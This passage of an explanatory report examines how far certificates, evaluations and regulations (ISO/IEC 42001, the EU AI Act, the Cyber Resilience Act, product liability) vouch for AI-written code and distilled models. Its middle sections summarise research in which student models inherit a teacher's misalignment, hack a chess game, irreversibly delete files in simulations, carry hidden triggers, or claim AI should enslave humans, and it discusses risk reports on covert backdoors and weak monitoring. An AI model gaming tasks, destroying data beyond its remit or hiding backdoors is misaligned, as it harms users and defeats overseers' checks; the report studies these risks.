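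A high score for factual accuracy doesn't mean a particular reference is real. Tests of factual accuracy often consist of short questions with known answers. A model may answer these well and still make up a plausible title and list of authors when citing a source on an obscure topic. The score is also only a rate, like a security score, and it doesn't cover references that a person or another tool added.

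Readers can check a reference without knowing any of this. A title search usually shows within seconds whether the work exists. Checking whether the work supports the sentence that cites it takes longer, because somebody has to read the relevant part. A title search would not catch a real paper that found the opposite of what the sentence claims.

### Asking authors to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has experimental rules for its 2027 meeting that require every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each author can submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The public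 list had 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous meetings.

The video is a check on the paper itself, but it tests an author's understanding of the paper rather than its correctness. An author can clearly explain a proof that contains an error. Conversely, the theorem in Anthropic's ETH paper was correct, but people understood only parts of the text.

Understanding is still useful for finding errors. An author who understands a proof is more likely to notice a step that doesn't follow, and can tell other researchers which parts they could reuse. If an author can't explain how an experiment measured its results, reviewers have a good reason to look more closely. But in a recorded video, the author could read out an explanation written by a model, and reviewers can't interrupt to ask a question.

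## Datasets and models made by another model

A reader can check a proof without knowing who wrote it, but a training dataset is harder to judge because its flaws may appear only in the behavior of models trained on it.

Suppose a company has Model M write 10,000 programming exercises with answers, then uses them to train Model Q, which is smaller and cheaper to run. Researchers call this distillation, where one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Even if an engineer reads every exercise and finds nothing wrong, the data may still be unsafe to train on, and Q may be unsafe even though M passed its safety evaluation.

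### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data that have nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. Their experiments had five steps:

1. Give a model a trait, either by training it further or with a standing instruction such as "You love owls."
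2. Have this teacher do something unrelated, such as continue a sequence of numbers, write code or reason through a problem.
3. Filter out anything that refers to the trait. For the number sequences, the filter also rejects answers in the wrong format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining data.
5. Ask this student neutral questions, such as what its favorite animal is.

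A control student gets the same training on data from a model without the trait, so training on numbers can't by itself explain a difference between the two students. The team also tested students whose teachers preferred other animals, and for all but one or two animals, those students hardly ever named the animal being tested. Misalignment, here a tendency to give harmful or malicious answers, passed to students in the same way as a favorite animal.

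Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment and added new traits. With Qwen2.5-7B, a control student chose Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 0.06% of answers, compared with about 78% for a student trained on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher that favored Trump. They also trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would identify the biased teacher's sequence about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

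The effect varies by trait and by model. Students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait. According to Nature Asia, the original researchers cautioned that favorite animals and trees are simple traits, and that more complex ones needed further study.

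*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's skills and its tendency to cheat from outputs unrelated to either. In one experiment, a teacher that was good at counting letters answered 11,000 unrelated requests, and a student trained on its answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. In another, the teacher cheated at a chess game that a model can win only by hacking it. Students trained on that teacher's number sequences tried to hack the game in 58.3% of attempts, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. The chess students also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible numbers, and developers often distill models this way.

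### Why the starting model matters

In the original experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained a Nemotron model on the answers of their Qwen letter-counting teacher. The Nemotron model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9%.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. In simplified form, let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and let θ₀ + Δ be the teacher's weights once it has the trait. If Δ is small, the two models' outputs on an input *x* differ by about *J*Δ, where *J* measures how the output responds to small changes in the weights. One small training step toward the teacher's output, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

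η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

Multiplying this by Δ gives a number that is positive if the step goes in the teacher's direction and negative if it goes the other way:

Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from it, whatever *x* is about. Since the trait is part of Δ, the student may pick it up too. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the expression is no longer a square and can be negative.

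An experiment with a small image-recognition network shows the same thing. The teacher learns to recognize handwritten digits. The student is trained only on random noise, to match extra outputs of the teacher that have no assigned meaning. It still recognizes digits much better than chance. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the earlier theory assumed the teacher had taken only one training step. Their analysis covers many steps, where the strict guarantee no longer holds but part of the pull toward the teacher remains.

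However, a teacher model can also pass on a preference to a student that started from a different model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured the probability that small models gave to a teacher's favorite animal. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. When teacher and student came from different model families, 14% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points among them. This effect is weak, but more than chance would produce.

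Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a popular shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their tests, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the instructions from its training, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the original rate of 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. But because the effect can depend on instructions, a test under one set of instructions could miss a trait that appears under another.

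If Q and M started from different models, the company has less reason to worry, though it can't rule the problem out. To check whether they did, it needs to know which model each started from.

### What inspection can and can't find

The formula for a clean security scan also applies to a clean inspection of a dataset. Here *r* is the chance, before anyone looks, that the data carry a harmful trait. If the inspection flags harmful and harmless datasets equally often, *s* equals *f* and the formula reduces to

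P(harmful | clean inspection) = *r*

The company then learns nothing from the inspection and can rely only on what it already knew about the teacher. But for a proof in Lean, *s* is almost 1, so an accepted proof has almost no chance of being faulty, even if its author has a terrible record.

Better inspection of the data can help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a program that searches for the standing instruction that would make a model most likely to produce the data. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the instruction it found named the teacher's favorite animal. Hu and colleagues ran these searches with the same model that had generated the data, so an inspector would need to know which model that was. The method also relies on the trait coming from an instruction, so a trait trained into the teacher might be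 harder to recover.

Another option is to train a trial student on the dataset and test it, but a good result doesn't show that the dataset is safe for other students. Hu and colleagues found the trait in some datasets even though a student trained on them in the usual way didn't acquire it. When they changed the training method, the student did acquire the trait.

A dataset may carry information that no single example contains. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. Students trained on the remaining plans then acted in a simulation where their actions had consequences. They irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared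 with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned reversible actions from the same tasks.

Results varied widely between training runs. Stricter filtering didn't help. When another model audited 1,200 of the filtered plans, it removed only one, and in a simpler test the new students were no safer than before. Dang and colleagues suspect that the filter may be part of the problem. It removed between 39% and 84% of the plans from the deletion-prone teachers, but almost none from the control teachers. Each remaining plan was harmless, but the selection may have carried information about the teacher. This can't be the full explanation, because with larger models the filter kept most of the plans and students still acquired the habit.

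A teacher can even pass on a trait through text it didn't write. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a Llama model to give harmful advice and used it as the teacher. They tested students that began as ordinary copies of Llama:

| How the student learned | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No training from the teacher | 6.7% |
| From the teacher's answers to general questions, after filtering | 57.6% |
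| From its own answers to those questions, scored by the teacher | 67.2% |
| From correct answers to math problems, with the teacher's probabilities for each token | 21.8% |

The teacher itself gave harmful answers 83.3% of the time. An engineer reading the math answers would have found only correct mathematics, because the harmful influence came from the teacher's probabilities. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines the kind of misalignment passed on and the data determine the amount.

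### Code with undisclosed flaws

The data in subliminal learning look harmless, but data with visible flaws can also affect a model well beyond the task they cover. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe one such effect, which they first reported in 2025 and named emergent misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability and no comment or warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while a similarly trained GPT-4.1 gave them about half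 the time.

Models did not become misaligned like this when they were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code with prompts in which the user asked for vulnerabilities, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the misalignment depends on the intent the answers seem to express. An answer that adds a flaw to someone's program looks malicious unless they asked for it. A security scanner that checked only the code would give identical results for both insecure datasets, even though only one of them produces a misaligned model.

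A test of refusals could also miss the change, because the model trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models that the team had trained to accept such requests accepted them but did not become broadly misaligned.

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that the same internal features drive many kinds of bad behavior, so strengthening a feature in one setting affects the others. Betley and colleagues cite a study which found that training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. Other studies reduced misalignment by suppressing such features. The effect also occurs in models that never had safety training, so safety training is not the cause. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training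 could help predict which questions it would later answer badly.

It may take a lot of bad code to cause this. In one study that Betley and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. If M's exercises had the 38% failure rate of Veracode's October tests, they would be well below that threshold. But the threshold comes from one set of experiments, and Q could learn to write the same security flaws even below it.

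### Does a safe teacher produce a safe student?

Evidence that M is safe is some reason to trust its data, just as evidence of a harmful trait in M is a reason to distrust it. But it is only weak evidence that Q is safe, because the testers did not evaluate Q.

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *SafeTune* (2026) cites an early experiment in which fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made a leading model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers have since found the same effect in several model families. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from below 10% to as high as 87%. The models could still detect harmful requests but no longer refused them.

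Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, can also make the student less safe. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that students became more useful but also more willing to help with harmful requests after learning ordinary tasks from a teacher. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a student learned from the answers of Meditron, a medical model. The student gave unsafe answers to 43 of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 23 for the model it started from and 33 for Meditron, which was therefore a poor example of a safe teacher.

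Programming exercises contain few harmful requests, so Q would see few examples of M refusing one. Learning the exercises could also overwrite the weights that Q's own refusals depend on. *DART* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which a student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that even among teachers used specifically for safety training, larger or more capable ones did not always produce safer students.

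Under the right conditions, though, safety can pass from teacher to student. Askin and colleagues took models they had made misaligned and trained them with an aligned teacher on general questions. The rate of harmful answers fell nearly to its level before the misalignment, whichever training method they used. They suggest this worked so well because the models had received extensive safety training before being misaligned, so the new training could restore earlier behavior. *SafeSteer* (2026) deliberately distilled safety from a teacher that refused nearly everything. The student learned the safer behavior without the teacher's habit of refusing harmless requests.

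These results are consistent with the failures. A student is more likely to become safe if its developer designs the training for that purpose, or if it and its teacher start from the same safe model. The company can't infer either condition from M's evaluation result, so it has to test Q. The tests should include situations unlike the exercises, since both subliminal learning and emergent misalignment can change behavior far from the training task. Even then, they could miss behavior that depends on a rare trigger. Dubiński and colleagues used number sequences to pass such a behavior to students, which answered in French on 23.5% of prompts that contained a female name and never on the others.

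### What a record for generated data would need to name

Dang and colleagues want developers to treat the provenance of distilled models as part of the case for their safety. A label such as "10,000 exercises, checked for harmful content" would leave out most of what the experiments found to matter. A useful record would name at least the following:

| Part of the record | Why the company would need it |
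|---|---|
| The exact version of the teacher, and the model it started from | Traits pass most easily between models with the same starting point |
| The teacher's standing instructions | They can influence every answer without appearing in the data |
| The full requests, as well as the answers | The same insecure code had different effects depending on the request |
| The filter's rules, and what it removed | The selection may carry information that no single example does |
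| Any model that scored the examples or supplied probabilities | A model can pass on a trait through text that it didn't write |
| A hash of the finished dataset | It ties the record to one file |

Standing instructions given to a model are easy to leave out of the dataset it produces. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued number sequences, then removed that instruction from the dataset. Models trained on the numbers gave misaligned answers, while numbers that GPT-4o produced without the instruction had almost no such effect. Numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often in the data, which was a clue, but a record of the instruction would have been much clearer.

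The record also has to go back more than one step, because M may have been trained on data from another model. Developers often can't trace that history. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes how organizations download fine-tuned models from public sites and reuse them with incomplete information about their training. If M is a hosted model, its provider may not offer a name that always refers to the same version, so even an honest company might be unable to fill in the first row of the table.

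If somebody later found a harmful trait in M, the company could use a complete record to identify which models to investigate and which data to discard. But the record wouldn't show that Q was safe or give the maintainer a security score for Q's code.

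## Company certificates, model rules and responsibility for the product

The maintainer gives the project away, but a company can build it into a product it sells. Suppose a small French company sells a program that backs up family photos. The login code comes from the maintainer's project and includes M's forty lines, and the company's own programmers used M to write about a third of the rest. The company used M as a tool and ships only the code, not M itself.

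M's developer has a certificate for how it manages its work, M falls under European rules for AI models, and the French company has legal duties for the program it sells.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organization uses to control its work with AI. According to NSF's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System*, clauses 4 to 10 cover the organization's circumstances, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement, and planning must include risk and impact assessments. Annex A lists controls for matters such as bias, accountability and data governance. The organization decides which controls it needs and records its reasons.

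An auditor reads these documents, interviews staff and looks at a sample of records. If a procedure requires a manager to read a risk assessment before approving each new model, the auditor looks for the assessment and the approval. The auditor could find that everyone had followed the procedure even if the assessment wrongly concluded that the model writes secure code. A separate standard for auditing firms, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, is meant to make their audits competent and consistent.

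Every certificate has a scope statement identifying the part of the organization the auditor examined. A typical one might read "the management system for developing and providing hosted language models", followed by the addresses of two offices. It may leave out a subsidiary or a research team, so a buyer should check that it covers the people who made M. Even if the statement names M, it means only that the auditor examined how the company develops M. SAI Assurance's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Information Technology Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* describes the standard as a way of managing AI risks across an organization "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

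In *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, DNV, which sells these audits, tells companies that a certificate demonstrates their "commitment to safe, responsible and ethical" AI. A company with that commitment can still make a model that writes login code accepting expired sessions. The international rules for certification bodies forbid clients to put a management-system mark on a product, since customers might think someone had tested it.

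The certificate still has some value to the French company. If M's developer discovers that one version of M wrote faulty login code, good records would help it identify and warn the customers who used that version.

### What the AI Act requires for a model like M

AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard's focus on an organization's practices with the EU AI Act's focus on individual AI systems. The act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Since August 2, 2025, the provider of such a model has had to:

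- keep technical documentation about how it trained and tested the model
- give documentation to companies that build the model into AI systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

The act sets further rules for the most capable models because it treats them as a possible "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

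A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives providers a recognized way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories with the most capable models to assess four risks in particular: loss of human control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cyberattack assessment concerns M's ability to help an attacker, not the security of the code M writes.

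The duty to share documentation probably doesn't extend to the French company, though it looks more promising. The act requires the documentation to be shared with companies that intend to integrate the model into an AI system. The French company only used M to write code, and a photo backup program doesn't become an AI system just because an AI wrote part of it. If the company added a feature in which M sorted the photos, it would be entitled to the documentation. The firm that made the coding assistant is entitled to it, but this rule doesn't require the firm to pass it on to the assistant's users.

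The documentation might not help much anyway. The act's list of required contents includes the model's intended tasks, usage restrictions, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The documentation should also give readers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A conscientious provider could report security pass rates for each kind of flaw under that heading, but they aren't on the list of required contents.

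### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Some developers also publish their own assessments of how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15. It deals with three kinds of catastrophic risk, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

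This rating would not cover a careless flaw in the login code. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's definition, which covers computations that a fully informed, reasonable person would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the company's rules for the model. He notes that the misalignment scenario explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, and he finds it odd that the report does not list cyberattacks among its main risks.

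The report has some bearing on deliberate flaws. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, one of which is a model hiding backdoors in code to help later, misaligned models. The report's first main claim is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as planning something without mentioning it in their written reasoning. If that is true of M, it's a reason to think M didn't deliberately hide a backdoor in the forty lines. The maintainer would still have to ask whether the contributor used a version that the report covers.

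Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds, according to whether anyone knows about it and how widely it appears, and breaks the risk from each kind into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as a matter of accounting but doesn't know how anyone could measure its factors. The formula does show why a model's abilities matter. If a new model is no more likely to be misaligned than the old one, but could do three times as much harm and is twice as likely to get past the safeguards, the risk is six times as high. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert abilities.

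In October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

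Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

METR had already cited limited capabilities as one reason for considering the risk low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Reassurance based on limited capabilities gets weaker with each more capable model, even if nothing else about the developer changes, and it may be near its limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access, METR again agreed that catastrophic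 risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research.

For the French company, an assessment of M from last July is therefore a poor guide to a model that comes out next spring.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on the manufacturer of a "product with digital elements", a category that includes ordinary software. The French company is the manufacturer because it sells the program under its own name. The act mostly leaves out open-source projects that nobody runs as a business, so the maintainer doesn't count as a manufacturer.

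cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII* divides the main requirements into properties that the product must have and processes that the manufacturer must run. The required properties include protection against unauthorized access, for example through authentication, which is the job of the login code. The company may not sell the program with exploitable vulnerabilities it knows about. It has to assess the program's security risks, and then normally fix vulnerabilities for at least five years. It must also draw up a list of the program's components. That list would name the maintainer's project, but it wouldn't have to name M.

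Manufacturers assess compliance themselves for most products and, as EY points out, do so under their own responsibility. Some products that matter more for security need an outside assessment. A photo backup program would probably be an ordinary product that its manufacturer can assess.

Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they use components from third parties, including free ones. The act's recitals, which explain its provisions, suggest four ways to do this:

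| Suggested check | Could the company apply it to the maintainer's project? | Could it apply it to code that M wrote for the company? |
|---|---|---|
| See whether the component has a CE mark, which shows that its maker declares it compliant | Probably not, because the project isn't a commercial product | No |
| Look at its history of security updates | Yes | No, because the code is new |
| Search public databases of known vulnerabilities | Yes | No, because nobody else has the code |
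| Carry out additional security tests | Yes | Yes |

The act doesn't say whether code from an AI model counts as a third-party component, but it makes little difference here. If M's code counts as a component, testing is the only one of the four checks that works for it. If it counts as the company's own code, the company has to make sure it meets the requirements, like any other part of the program.

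Manufacturers must also report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it. The recitals give weaknesses in a product's identification and authentication functions as an example. If someone used the expired-session flaw to access customers' photos, the French company would have to report it, whichever model wrote the code.

### The new Product Liability Directive

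The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities fine a manufacturer or take a product off the market, but it doesn't compensate customers. They can seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud.

The manufacturer's liability is strict, so the customer has to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the customer has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, which might include its test results and its records of what M wrote. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the program was defective unless the company proves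 otherwise.

Suppose an attacker logs in with an expired session and deletes a family's photos. The directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use for work, so the family can claim for any financial loss, such as the cost of recovering the photos. The company can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker. If the attacker only copied the photos, the family would need to rely on data-protection law or another part of national law, because a breach of privacy alone doesn't give them a claim under the directive.

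The maker of a defective component can also be liable. The maintainer is exempt because the directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It is less clear whether M's developer could be liable. A component can be intangible, and M's code is part of the finished program. But under the recitals, the "mere source code of software" is information rather than a product, and M supplied source code. A lawyer might argue instead that M itself was a defective product. No court has ruled on these questions under the new directive, because it applies only to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

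That date is one of several that determine the company's position in early December 2026:

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| AI Act: duties on providers of general-purpose models | Since August 2, 2025 |
| AI Act: the Commission's power to enforce those duties | Since August 2, 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Since September 11, 2026 |
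| Product Liability Directive | To products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: security requirements and due diligence | From December 11, 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act has been in force since December 10, 2024, but most of its requirements don't yet apply to a company that sells the program today. The old liability rules will continue to govern copies sold before the new directive applies, and lawyers have long disagreed about how far those rules cover software.

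### Would the model's compliance help the company?

If the family sues, the company could show that M's developer held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, followed the code of practice and published a favorable risk assessment. None of this is a defense under the directive. The court has to decide whether the backup program was safe enough, and a program that lets strangers delete photos has the same defect whether or not the model that wrote it was compliant.

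The defense that comes closest to working is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Even if the company argues that nobody can predict what a language model will write, this defense depends on whether the defect could be discovered, and anyone can discover this one by logging in, waiting for the session to expire and trying again. The defense would be stronger for a backdoor that someone had designed to escape every known test.

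EU law sometimes lets compliance with one set of rules count toward another. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. In this case, both sets of rules apply to the same product. No similar rule lets a manufacturer rely on the compliance of a model it used as a tool.

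M's compliance could still help the company in less direct ways. A regulator deciding on a fine might see a careful choice of model as a sign that the company took security seriously, especially if it had looked up M's security scores. A court might do the same in a negligence claim, where carefulness matters. The company could also try to recover its costs from M's developer, though a breach by the developer would help it more there than M's compliance. Its contract with the developer will usually determine how much it can recover, and a promise to cover copyright claims wouldn't help with deleted photos.

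### The American attestation form

The United States tried something closer to the certificate with companies that sell software to the federal government. Biden administration memoranda required agencies to get a signed form from the producer before using certain software. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate* explains that the producer attested to following secure development practices from a NIST framework. Because the form covered the company's methods, a company could sign it truthfully and still ship the login flaw.

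On January 23, 2026, the White House budget office ended the secure software attestation requirement. In its memorandum, the office said that the old rules "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Agencies may still use the common attestation form, but they now decide what assurance they need. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) adds that the office faulted the old approach for ignoring insecure hardware.

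Not everyone in the industry had found the form a burden. Lipner, writing for the industry group SAFECode in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, says that any company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the framework's requirements. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered too few of those requirements. In *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*, CyberScoop quotes a former Biden administration official who called the decision to rescind the memo the Trump administration's first major step back on cybersecurity policy. The French company might now have to meet two different sets of requirements to sell its program to two American agencies.

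### Model provider or manufacturer?

The first argument for putting more of the duty on M's developer is that it may be able to fix a flaw for much less than its customers spend dealing with it. Suppose M often writes code that lets users forge log entries, and 10,000 companies each spend €2,000 a year finding and fixing this, or €20 million in total. Suppose also that M's developer could remove the flaw through training for €5 million. The developer has little financial reason to do so if its customers bear the cost of every failure. A small customer can't negotiate better terms, see M's training data or test M for rare triggers. Switching to a competitor wouldn't solve the problem either, because nearly every model in the Bochum tests had trouble with log injection.

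But M's developer doesn't know how the code will be used. The same forty lines might end up in a school project or in a hospital's records system. The developer can't stop a customer from removing a check, and it can't release a security update for a program it has never seen. If it had to pay for every failure, it might raise its prices or stop M from writing login code. A developer that gives away its model's weights would have no customers to share the cost with.

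The French company, by contrast, chooses which code to ship, knows what the program is for, and can test the finished version and send out a fix. Suing the company is also more practical for the family, because they know who sold them the program. To sue a model developer, they would first need to prove which model wrote the faulty lines, and existing records rarely show that.

The weakness of this arrangement is that some manufacturers can't do the checking. In the test by Wu and colleagues, much of the working code that agents wrote was insecure, and a five-person company may not notice. Making the company liable gives it a reason to check the code or hire someone who can, but doesn't give it the skill to check.

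On balance, the manufacturer seems the right party to answer to the customer, since only it can inspect the finished program before anyone relies on it. Model providers could still have stronger duties where they have information that manufacturers can't get. For example, a provider could be required to give each version a fixed name, publish its security results for each kind of flaw, and tell customers when it discovers a recurring flaw. These duties would help the French company too, but it doesn't build M into its product, so they would have to cover customers that the AI Act's documentation rule leaves out.

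There is also a good argument for making the provider pay when a flaw came from the model and reasonable testing couldn't have found it, as with a well-hidden backdoor. The company could have found the expired session flaw with one test, so that argument doesn't apply to it.

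## How buyers and developers misread or game these claims

The French company advertises its photo backup program on its website as "built with certified safe AI". A customer may take this to mean that somebody has tested the program, but the certificate covers only how M's developer manages its work. The company's marketing team has misread the certificate if it believes the same thing as the customer, and is gaming the claim if it knows what the certificate covers and hopes that nobody will ask.

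A customer is equally wrong whether they misread the claim or the developer gamed it, and outsiders often can't tell which happened. The headline that called the language model KL3M "free of copyright infringement" is one example.

### Confidence in insecure code

The best-known experiment on misplaced confidence used an early code-writing model, OpenAI's Codex. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks. An AI assistant was available to 33 of them but not to the other 14. On four of the tasks, the group with the assistant wrote fewer secure answers:

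| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

Each person in the group without the assistant makes up seven percentage points of the last column, so these gaps are uncertain. The fifth task, in C, gave mixed results. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

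On every task, people with the assistant still rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to do worst. On the folder task, assistant users whose answers were insecure rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those whose answers were secure.

A newer experiment with professionals produced only partly similar results. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 developers each do one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. One task was to set up an encrypted connection, and the other to let a program read a Gmail inbox with the user's permission. Although the developers knew that the researchers would assess security, none of the analyzed programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot, and Copilot had no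 significant effect on the kinds of mistakes.

Most developers thought they had done well. They said their solution was insecure after only 3 of the 44 tasks with Copilot and 8 of the 44 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, so overconfidence may be a general problem among programmers rather than one that AI causes.

On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. None of those programs was fully secure, so Copilot doubled the number of programs that had security flaws but worked well enough to ship.

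Mousavi and colleagues later asked Copilot to review the code from 38 of these sessions for security. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 programs that could have used an outdated encryption protocol, but on the Gmail task it neither fixed nor mentioned three of the five kinds of flaw. So a developer who takes "reviewed by AI" to mean "secure" would repeat the original mistake.

### Do labels change what reviewers check?

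Programmers who use AI assistants may leave security for later. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, found that they considered security less while writing code and more while reviewing it. It therefore matters whether a label such as "written by Model M" makes reviewers more careful.

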